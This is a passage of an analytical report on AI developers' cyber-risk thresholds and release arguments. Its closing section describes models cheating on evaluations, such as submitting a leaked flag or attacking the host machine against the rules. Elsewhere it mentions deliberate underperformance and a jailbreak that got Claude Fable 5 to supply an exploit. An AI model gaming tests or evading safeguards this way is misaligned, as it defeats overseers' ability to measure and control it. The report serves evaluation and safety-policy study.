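Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a single dangerous level for cyber, Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's definitions describe things a model could do in a test, whereas Google's describes only the real-world result and doesn't specify how much uplift is "sufficient" or how much harm is "severe". Testers must estimate how attackers would use the model before they can derive a pass mark from Google's definition.

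Google also sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Google can base the alert on test results, expert opinion and other information. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, which is useful because models can improve a lot within months. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the alert threshold.

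When a model sets off the alert, Google works with internal and external experts to study how close it is to the dangerous level, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the dangerous level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders do not know the threshold's value, so they cannot tell whether a change was justified or just convenient for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro has set off the cyber alert without reaching the dangerous level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

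A model that reaches the level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases it. An internal body, which the framework calls only "the appropriate governance function", decides whether the argument is good enough. Google also recommends securing the model's weights to a standard meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. For cyber, it argues that automated defence and society's ability to adapt make the extra cost unjustified, even though states might want such a model. This argument depends on defenders keeping up with attackers.

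For misuse, Google requires these deployment safeguards only before external release, while OpenAI's Critical level also restricts development. Google has separate misalignment levels for the danger of a model acting on its own inside the company. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe, but did not create one for cyber.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, approved of the new tracked levels and the higher security standard but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

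Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025 that uses a similar two-step system. A yellow line gives early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. A red line marks intolerable risk and calls for suspending development or release. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber-offence in the laboratory's tests of July 2025, but later models have made that result outdated as a guide to the frontier.

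| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Evidence | Automated tests with unpublished indicative thresholds, deep dives, overall judgement | The same | Early-warning tests with an unpublished alert threshold, expert analysis, overall judgement |
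| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | The same | An internal governance body |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use; security controls | Development halts until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards and security controls | Safety case and safeguards before external release; recommended security standard for the weights |

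The consequences in the bottom row can weaken if a competitor is less careful. Google considers whether another public model has the same ability and weaker protections, because its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a similar case, but it must first confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make OpenAI's exception harder to abuse, but under both policies the same test result can lead to different safeguards in different years.

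### How other companies draw the line

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, finds that company policies are converging on two concerns. One is that a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is that it could carry out a whole attack on its own. The policies call for further safeguards when a model has either ability and could enable serious harm.

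The companies agree less than they seem to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects their definitions, which differ widely. The table includes any figure or comparison that could help a tester decide whether a model meets a definition.

| Company and level | What counts as dangerous | Figure or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Critical | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking; help beyond public tools |
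| Anthropic, policy version 2.2, no level given | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Meta, outcome "Cyber 1" | Automatically breaking into a company network that follows best security practice | Much cheaper than black-market services, or quick |
| Meta, outcome "Cyber 2" | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can repair them | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average; much cheaper than black-market services |
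| Microsoft, Critical | Helping a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or helping well-resourced experts attack hardened targets in new ways | None |
| Magic, Critical | Making real attacks much cheaper for an expert, or putting critical infrastructure within a student's reach | At least ten times cheaper; three months and $1 million of computing for the student |

Anthropic's entry differs from the rest because it has no risk level. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy named a dangerous cyber ability, with examples such as new chains of zero-day exploits and large intrusions that are hard to detect, but did not place it on a scale of risk levels like OpenAI's. Anthropic instead ties a model's protections to risk tiers. Jackson and colleagues point to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which the company sets out tiers for AI-enabled attacks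 and considers how novel, persistent and automated the attacks are.

Unlike most of the others, Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent. It then describes a scenario in which an attacker brings about that outcome, and finally identifies the ability a model would need. For "Cyber 1", that ability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. Meta's third cyber outcome is widespread economic damage from large-scale scams, which ordinary hacking tests do not measure.

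Some developers had set no cyber threshold when Jackson and colleagues wrote in January 2026. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia recognised the risk but had not defined a threshold for it.

Most of these definitions also give little weight to highly skilled attackers, though Microsoft's and Magic's are exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that policies concentrate on beginners, although the best-resourced groups may be able to do the most harm. A model that doubled an expert team's productivity but could neither teach a beginner nor work alone might cross few of the other companies' thresholds, even if the team then did far more damage than any beginner could.

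### From a percentage to harm in the world

A definition like Google's is about expected harm, which depends on how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Suppose criminals in an invented country attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A new model that doubles the success rate raises this to $200 million. If the model also enables enough new attackers to increase attempts fivefold, the expected loss is $1 billion.

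A cyber evaluation gives some information about the success rate, but almost none about how many people will try, what they will attack, or how quickly defenders will use the same model to repair their systems. In this example, most of the extra harm comes from new attackers, whose number cannot be measured in a test environment.

Even if a threshold is defined only by what the model can do, a test result can fall well short of showing that the model has crossed it. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench shows an ability close to the one Meta links to "Cyber 1". But the UK AI Security Institute would not say whether the same model could attack well-defended networks, which is the outcome that worries Meta.

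In OpenAI's classifications, a high percentage on an easy test can go with a lower level than a modest percentage on a hard one. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High, although it scored 76% on the company's capture-the-flag test. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company instead began planning as though each new model could reach that level. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Astra, which it classified as Critical, scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym.

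The Frontier Model Forum compares several points between computing power and harm where a threshold could be set. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. Risk, expressed as likelihood and severity, is what people care about, but it is very hard to estimate. Most companies chose capability because it lies between the two. Thresholds based on outcomes, such as Meta's, connect the model directly to harm, but it is difficult to write realistic scenarios that cover everything important and then test them.

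Developers could combine these. The Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need attention, then comparing a new model with an older reference model to see whether its ability has changed materially. This comparison is easier than an absolute judgement, but it shows only that the new model is stronger. Someone still has to decide what level of ability is dangerous.

The Forum's members have also not agreed on some of the terms on which that decision depends, including what makes uplift "significant", what counts as "state of the art" security, and how much evidence is enough. It is also unclear how to compare a small amount of help for thousands of beginners with a large amount for one attacker. Even OpenAI defines severe harm differently in two of its own documents. The Critical level in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 3 in the Frontier Governance Framework describe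 the same cyber ability in almost the same words. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This suggests that OpenAI did not calculate the capability level from the amount of harm, since such different amounts should have produced different levels.

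### The case for numbers and the case for judgement

None of the cyber definitions described here includes a test score that automatically triggers action. xAI had thresholds tied to benchmarks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only plans for other areas. METR, a non-profit, has proposed illustrative cyber thresholds based on common benchmarks, but they do not bind any developer.

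Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people know when a model is getting close to one. A number set in advance makes it harder for a company to reinterpret its policy once a valuable model is ready to sell. It would also let outsiders compare companies, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is difficult while each developer decides what "significant" means.

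They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect which others. Each arrow comes with probabilities, and new evidence about one fact changes the estimates for everything that depends on it. A benchmark score would then be one piece of evidence, alongside expert testing and information about real attacks.

A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a model can write convincing personal messages for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). If it can, they expect 6% of targets to fall for a message; if it can't, they expect 2%. Their overall estimate is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 2%, or 4.8%. A new evaluation then raises the 70% to 90%, and the estimate becomes 5.6%. That change would put the model over a 5% limit if the developer had set one.

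The real proposal has many more variables. The paper uses phishing as its example and does not set a final threshold. Phishing is probably one of the easier cases, because attacks are common enough to provide data. A network for the first zero-day attack on a power grid would need probabilities for events that have rarely or never happened. Experts would have to estimate these, so the result would still depend heavily on their judgement. It would still be an improvement on a committee's overall impression, because other people could see each estimate, dispute it and find out how much it affects the result.

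The best argument for judgement is that cyber tests have been too unreliable for a policy to depend on their scores alone. If OpenAI had defined High in 2025 as a score on its capture-the-flag test, it would have needed a new definition by September 2026, when it retired the test as too easy. Under a rule based on ExploitBench, Astra's score of 100% would have been accepted even though it may have been inflated. A score can also be too low, for example because of a small computing budget. Unlike a fixed cut-off, reviewers who know about such problems can correct for them.

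But the people who make this judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. They may be right to discount an inflated score, but they could also discount a score because it is inconvenient.

A fixed score works well as a trigger for closer study or temporary precautions, because a false alarm wastes some time and money while a missed warning could be much worse. The final classification needs people who can examine how the model got its score. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert threshold already have roughly this role, and the main remaining step is to publish them. Keeping the numbers private does not stop a developer from aiming just below them, since the developer already knows them. Publishing them, with the reason for any later change, would let outsiders see when a company had received a warning and what it did next.

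## How have developers argued from test results to a release?

Developers have used three kinds of argument from test results to a release. In a rule-out, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause the harm described in the developer's policy. In a precautionary release, the developer cannot show that the model is too weak, so it adds the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. In a restricted release, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and limits who can use its full abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer rely on rule-outs for their strongest models, so their decisions now depend mainly on whether the safeguards work. Developers of weaker models still argue from their models' failures on tests.

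### Rule-out: the model failed, so it is below the threshold

The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs certain skills to cause the harm that the threshold describes, and the tests measure those skills.
2. The testers brought out the most the model could do.
3. The model still failed.
4. The model is therefore below the threshold, and the developer can release it without the safeguards that the threshold requires.

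Published scores are usually enough to show whether the model failed the tests. It is much harder to show that the tests measure the right skills and that the testers tried hard enough.

OpenAI (2025) made this argument in April 2025 for o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and o4-mini solved 41%. OpenAI considered both results too low for its High level.

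The company also built two cyber-range scenarios, one imitating the network of a small online shop and the other an easier exercise with two machines. Testers ran each scenario three ways: with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the code needed to solve it. Neither model completed either scenario until it had that code. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the models independently, reported that neither solved any of its four hard challenges. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

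OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that both models were below High. The framework therefore did not require a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which OpenAI argues that its protections are good enough.

Running each scenario with different amounts of help made this rule-out more convincing, because it showed roughly how far the models were from success. It also showed that o4-mini nearly succeeded in the easier scenario without any help, reaching every milestone OpenAI tracked and failing only to carry out the final step properly. OpenAI had tested versions that did not refuse requests and had tried custom training, but it still described its results as lower bounds on the models' ability.

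GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, completed both scenarios. OpenAI could therefore have used them to rule out High in newer models for only a short time, though this doesn't show that it was wrong about o3. OpenAI again ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex, which it called "very capable" in cybersecurity, but warned that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

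### How much depends on elicitation

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is above a threshold. With good elicitation, a model above the threshold fails the test only 5% of the time, while a model below it fails 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If poor tools make a model above the threshold fail 40% of the time instead, the same failure leaves the chance at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90), or about 31%, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which case applies.

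METR, which examined o3 and o4-mini before their release, made a similar but more general objection. According to OpenAI's summary, METR argued that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a model after training. It suggested testing during development, checking whether models deliberately underperform, and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. METR raised this objection even though it did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

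Amazon's case for Nova 2.0 Lite leaves more of these questions open. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the model scored above 85% on general tests of security knowledge. On Cybench, it improved on its predecessors by up to 7.5%, mostly on the easier challenges, and it often needed guidance. It could find a weakness in a program but could not turn it into a working attack.

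Amazon's testers then used Hack The Box, an online platform with practice machines and networks for people learning to hack. The model first worked alone, and where it failed, the testers gave it more context. They also tested it as an assistant to a person. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of a human baseline, and concluded that the model had not crossed Amazon's critical threshold.

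Testing the model alongside a person was a good choice, because Amazon's threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help. But Krishna and colleagues give no success rates for the Hack The Box tests, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to that threshold. The outside auditors they name reviewed the work on weapons and on automated AI research, not the cyber tests.

Amazon's interpretation of some of the failures is also a problem. For example, it praises the model for focusing on legitimate assessment instead of aggressive exploitation when it met access controls. If safety training made the model hold back, its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't have continued. Amazon doesn't mention testing a version without safety training in its account of the cyber work. Its conclusion is probably still right, since the model struggled with challenges that much stronger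 models solve every time, but the same evidence would not be good enough for a model near the threshold.

### Are the tests necessary steps to harm?

Even perfect elicitation would not justify a rule-out if an attacker could do serious damage without the skill the model lacks. A model that can't carry out a whole attack may also still be dangerous if its user can do the missing part. The o3 tests only partly addressed this. OpenAI used its range to measure what the model could do on its own, with hints, or with solution code, while Pattern Labs gave an opinion about the model's value to a moderately skilled person. Neither compared teams of people working with and without the model.

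OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains more fully why the company considered certain skills necessary. It reports that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, and that each had required the attackers to find advanced exploits that work in real operations, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose one test for each skill, set a pass mark on each, and reasoned that a model that failed any of the three was below High.

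This argument is useful, but the incidents in OpenAI's study could only show what attackers had needed so far. Consistency might matter less to someone who can run a cheap model hundreds of times and needs only one success. Repeated failures would increase the risk of discovery, but some targets have little monitoring. Attackers might also supply one of the skills themselves. If a model fails a consistency test, that is therefore better evidence that it can't run a large, quiet campaign than that it can't help with one.

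### Releases that argue from comparison

Meta and Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, argued that releasing their models would add little risk because people could already download others that were about as good at attacking computers. This is easier to establish than an ordinary rule-out because it doesn't require the model to be harmless.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model built to write and reason about code. It has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta compared it with three open models from 2025. The table gives the results with ten attempts allowed on each task.

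| Model | Cybench challenges solved | Hack The Box machines compromised | Intermediate steps completed on those machines, average | Private exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 41.0% | 1 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54.2% | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 53.7% | 2 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 41.9% | 2 of 12 |

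The failure on the Hack The Box machines is particularly informative because the testers gave the models so much help. They described the target and the types of flaw it contained, and when a model failed a step, they supplied the result so it could try the next one. The age of the comparison models does not weaken the argument, because a model that adds nothing to the open models of 2025 also adds nothing to the stronger ones people can download now.

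Meta gave the model only two basic tools and 15 minutes for each attempt. It defended the time limit by noting that successful attempts usually finished much earlier, but acknowledged that better tools might have revealed more ability. It also did not test the model in a realistic company network.

Meta's most doubtful decision was to leave out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to improve its harmful skills or remove its refusals. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but one expert could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. OpenAI had tested a retrained gpt-oss for this reason before releasing its weights. Meta's comparison with other open models partly addresses the problem, since people can retrain those models too. The comparison fails only if retraining would help Code World Model much more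 than the others, which Meta did not test. It says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

Reflection used similar reasoning in November 2026 for Beam, a much larger model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 private challenges from Irregular, each with a limit of 1,000 commands. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. The open models compared each solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-highest number. It did not solve the single expert challenge. Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam's average success rates on individual skills ranged from 43% to 60%, but it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

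Reflection rated Beam's effect on cyber risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially change the balance between attack and defence. It conceded that it had used a general harness not tuned for cybersecurity and that a better one would probably raise the scores. But it argued that performance dropped too sharply on harder challenges for a better harness to change the conclusion.

The scores give some reason to doubt that the tests elicited Beam's full ability. Most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, but Beam missed five of them while doing better than almost every other model on the hard ones. A lack of skill doesn't explain this pattern very well. The harness may have worked poorly with Beam, or Beam may have refused some tasks. Irregular's separate result is more reassuring, because Beam completed none of its end-to-end scenarios, while GPT-6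 Astra had completed nine of ten. Beam is probably well behind the frontier even if Reflection underestimated it.

Reflection could not rely on Beam to refuse harmful requests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, found that individual attempts to get harmful cyber help from Beam rarely worked, but that a persistent automated search could get it in most scenarios. The case for release therefore depended on Beam's limited ability and on Reflection's wider judgement that open release also helps defenders.

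Arguments from comparison have a further weakness when developers use them repeatedly. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one already available, on some agreed scale. After ten such releases, the best open model is about 63% more capable than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed limit, as an ordinary rule-out does.

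### Precaution: the developer cannot exclude the threshold

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so because it could not "rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough to reach the threshold", though it had no definitive evidence that the model did.

OpenAI's reasoning was:

1. A model at the High level would pass all three of its cyber tests, although a weaker model might pass them too.
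2. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.
3. OpenAI therefore could not conclude that the model was below High.
4. Wrongly treating the model as safe would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, so OpenAI would apply the High safeguards.

OpenAI states the first three points directly. The last, which makes uncertainty a reason to act, is implicit in its "precautionary approach".

The new model's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High, varied from test to test. The two models performed about equally on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, the score rose from 87% to 90%. The clearest improvement was on OpenAI's cyber range, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8.

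OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough, and it associates consistency with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the three-point improvement is about three attempts out of 102. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, chance could easily have decided which model passed. OpenAI has not published the mark, and the much larger gain on the range may have mattered more. But a precautionary rule works well here, because the model's exact position is too uncertain to rule out High confidently.

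The outside results were mixed. Irregular reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had average success rates of 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model, had scored 100%, 80% and 53% with a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. A developer could have used that result to argue that the model was below High, since the High definition includes automating whole operations, but OpenAI did not let one difficult outside test override its own three tests.

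OpenAI also disclosed what its tests leave out. Capture-the-flag challenges follow prepared routes, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range lacks the active defences and clutter of a real network. The model still failed one of the hardest scenarios on the range about avoiding detection. For these reasons, the company considers passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient.

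OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's evidence supports only the weaker claim that the model might have reached that level. The difference does not affect the safeguards, but it matters to anyone who uses the classification as a measure of what AI can do.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but still released it, with safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions and to give only limited help with the riskiest tasks that also have defensive uses. A two-stage monitor checked users' requests, the model's use of tools and its answers. OpenAI recorded strikes against suspicious accounts and sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Anyone with an account could use the advanced cyber abilities by default, but frequent users of the riskier ones had to verify their identity.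 OpenAI later applied a similar approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level.

Someone who thinks the model really was High could reasonably find default access too permissive, because a criminal with a new account might do damage before collecting enough strikes. OpenAI replies that defenders need the same skills and that they will soon spread anyway. Those are good reasons to help defenders, but weaker ones for giving everyone access from the first day.

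Developers also can't use the precautionary argument to determine how dangerous a model is. A model that passes every test might be slightly above the threshold or far above it, and under this argument developers would apply the same safeguards in both cases. OpenAI therefore needed a second threshold, Critical, and in August 2026 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that one too.

### What happens when every model passes

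Developers can use a test to rule out dangerous capability only if the model fails it. In the earlier example, a failed test with good elicitation reduced the chance that the model was dangerous from 50% to about 5%. Suppose the test has since become so easy that 98% of models pass it, both above and below the threshold. The chance would then stay at 50% whether the model passed or failed, so the test couldn't inform the developer's decision.

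Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had saturated nearly all of the company's cyber evaluations, including Cybench, which Anthropic no longer considered informative enough about frontier models. The company had similar trouble in other areas of risk. It turned partly to performance trends, which it called very noisy, and to subjective reports from its own staff. It acknowledged that its judgements of what models can do increasingly rest on opinion instead of clear test results.

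Harder tests can make it possible again, for a while, to rule out a capability. As of April, Mythos Preview had not completed the UK AI Security Institute's industrial range, and in outside tests it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched test sandbox. But a newer version completed the range in May, so a release decision based on the April failure would have needed revision by then.

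Anthropic had already changed its policy to depend less on ruling out dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to determine whether each model needed a given safety level's protections. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on the overall risk that remains after safeguards. If a model has passed a threshold but Anthropic thinks its protections keep the risk low, it may now describe the capability analysis in less detail, because the question of capability is "less load-bearing".

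Conceding that a model is dangerous makes sense when nobody seriously doubts its capability, but it makes mistakes about the safeguards more serious. Anyone who gets past the refusals can then use a dangerous model, whereas if testing had correctly ruled out dangerous capabilities, they would reach a model that is not very dangerous.

### Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to a small number of partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The argument can be set out in five steps:

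1. The model could do serious damage if anyone could use it.
2. Defenders could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.
3. Anthropic could choose trustworthy defenders and keep other people out.
4. Attackers would not get an equally capable model from someone else before the defenders had made progress.
5. Giving the model to those defenders would therefore do more good than either a public release or no release.

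The best evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous came from real software. With little human guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned many of them into working attacks. It also scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic built another test around Firefox 147, using flaws that Opus 4.6 had helped find and Mozilla had since fixed. The model under test got five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, 250 in total. It had to run its own code for a full pass, and a controlled crash earned half credit. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them very reliably.

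Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the Firefox test used the same two flaws, so the number of passes exaggerated the range of its skill. Anthropic reran the test without crashes from those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than older models. Across the tests it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test environment lacked the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a pass was not a complete attack on Firefox.

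Poor elicitation is a much smaller problem for this argument than for a rule-out. If Anthropic's testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model would have been more dangerous than the tests showed, and the case for restricting it would have been stronger. An inflated score could have led to unnecessary restrictions, but the danger was probably real, given the attacks on real software.

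The argument depends more heavily on who gets access. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for prohibited activity such as developing computer worms, risky work such as building exploits, and more ordinary work such as finding flaws. It did not automatically block any of these uses, because the partners needed these abilities. The company relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse and on monitoring to detect it.

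Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It could therefore have released the model generally, or later removed the restriction, without breaking that policy on this point. Anthropic deserves credit for taking a precaution it had not promised, but a voluntary decision gives outsiders less assurance about the next model. The company also disclosed that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

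People disagreed about whether the restriction was necessary. Some critics thought Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were overhyped and not much better than GPT-5.5's. If they had been right, withholding the model would have gained defenders very little time. Epoch AI replied that the April version, which partners received, was much better at developing exploits.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defended the decision by comparing it with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had worried in general terms about what a text generator might do, and the model turned out to be harmless. With Mythos, the danger was specific: unrestricted access would have given attackers unknown exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". That goes further than the tests, since the model failed against at least one fully patched system. But the main distinction is sound. Anthropic had seen the model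 produce the attacks that it was worried about, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had been guessing.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of this kind to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, split in the same way as the later 5.1 pair. Fable 5, the public version, passed riskier questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic worked with the US government to provide Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

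The model underlying Fable 5 was too dangerous for Anthropic to offer everyone without safeguards, so no test of that model could show that Fable 5 was safe. To release Fable 5, Anthropic had to show that ordinary users could not reach the model's dangerous abilities.

Within days, researchers at Amazon cast doubt on that case by finding a jailbreak, a way of writing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one instance, supply an exploit. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days, and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

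The government evidently thought the original safeguards were too weak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to its Mythos-class models. If so, an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model, and the incident was less serious than it first seemed. Cybersecurity experts had also urged the government to lift the ban. Still, the jailbreak showed that Anthropic's safeguards could miss requests they should have stopped, and the next failure might expose a more dangerous ability.

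Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

The 99% figure means that the technique still works in 1% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts may attract attention, however, and Anthropic said that any answers that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also applies to a known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle one that nobody has reported.

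Poireault reports that the new, stricter classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these mistakes. It had reason to err on the strict side, because it had just learned that its earlier setting was too permissive, and sending a harmless request to Opus 4.8 usually does less damage than helping with a real attack. Users whose ordinary work is interrupted can still fairly call the classifier too strict, especially if the original jailbreak offered attackers little.

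The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies had no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one, including a definition of a "universal" jailbreak, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also invited security researchers to submit new jailbreaks for Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne. This evidence is never complete, because a lack of reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody has found the right technique yet.

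Anthropic kept the arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It said that having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable "allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through verification programmes. The arrangement therefore depends on the safeguards stopping dangerous use of Fable and on the applicant checks keeping attackers away from Mythos.

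A new jailbreak can make evidence about safeguards outdated overnight. A company that runs the model on its own computers can respond by adding a classifier or suspending access, as Anthropic did in June. Developers of open-weight models can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Before release, they have to show that the model is not dangerous enough to need such control, or that it adds little to what attackers can already download. Reflection is already training a larger successor to Beam, for which either claim will be harder to support.

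## How can a model pass without doing the task, and how is that detected?

A developer can base a release decision on a pass only if it shows the skill the test was designed to measure. A model that cheats can pass without that skill. Two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI, have searched the records of their tests for cheating. They define cheating differently, which affects what they count.

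### Two definitions of cheating

Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement (Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). The model does not have to break a written rule. CAISI's *Background* adds that whether the model understood that the evaluator would object doesn't affect the validity of the score.

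AISI's definition of cheating depends on the limits that testers set for the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an action as cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and the model uses it as a shortcut to its goal, even if the attempt fails.

The same run can count as cheating under one definition but not the other. In the ferry-company test, suppose the tester accidentally leaves a copy of the flag on the model's workstation, and her instructions let the model read any file there. The model finds the flag and submits it. This is cheating by CAISI's definition, because the run did not measure whether the model could break into the booking site. It probably isn't cheating by AISI's definition, since the model stayed within its scope and broke no rule.

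Suppose the model attacks the computer that hosts the test, which her rules forbid. The attack fails, and the model then breaks into the booking site as intended. AISI would count this run as cheating, but CAISI's published cheating rates would leave it out because the pass is genuine.

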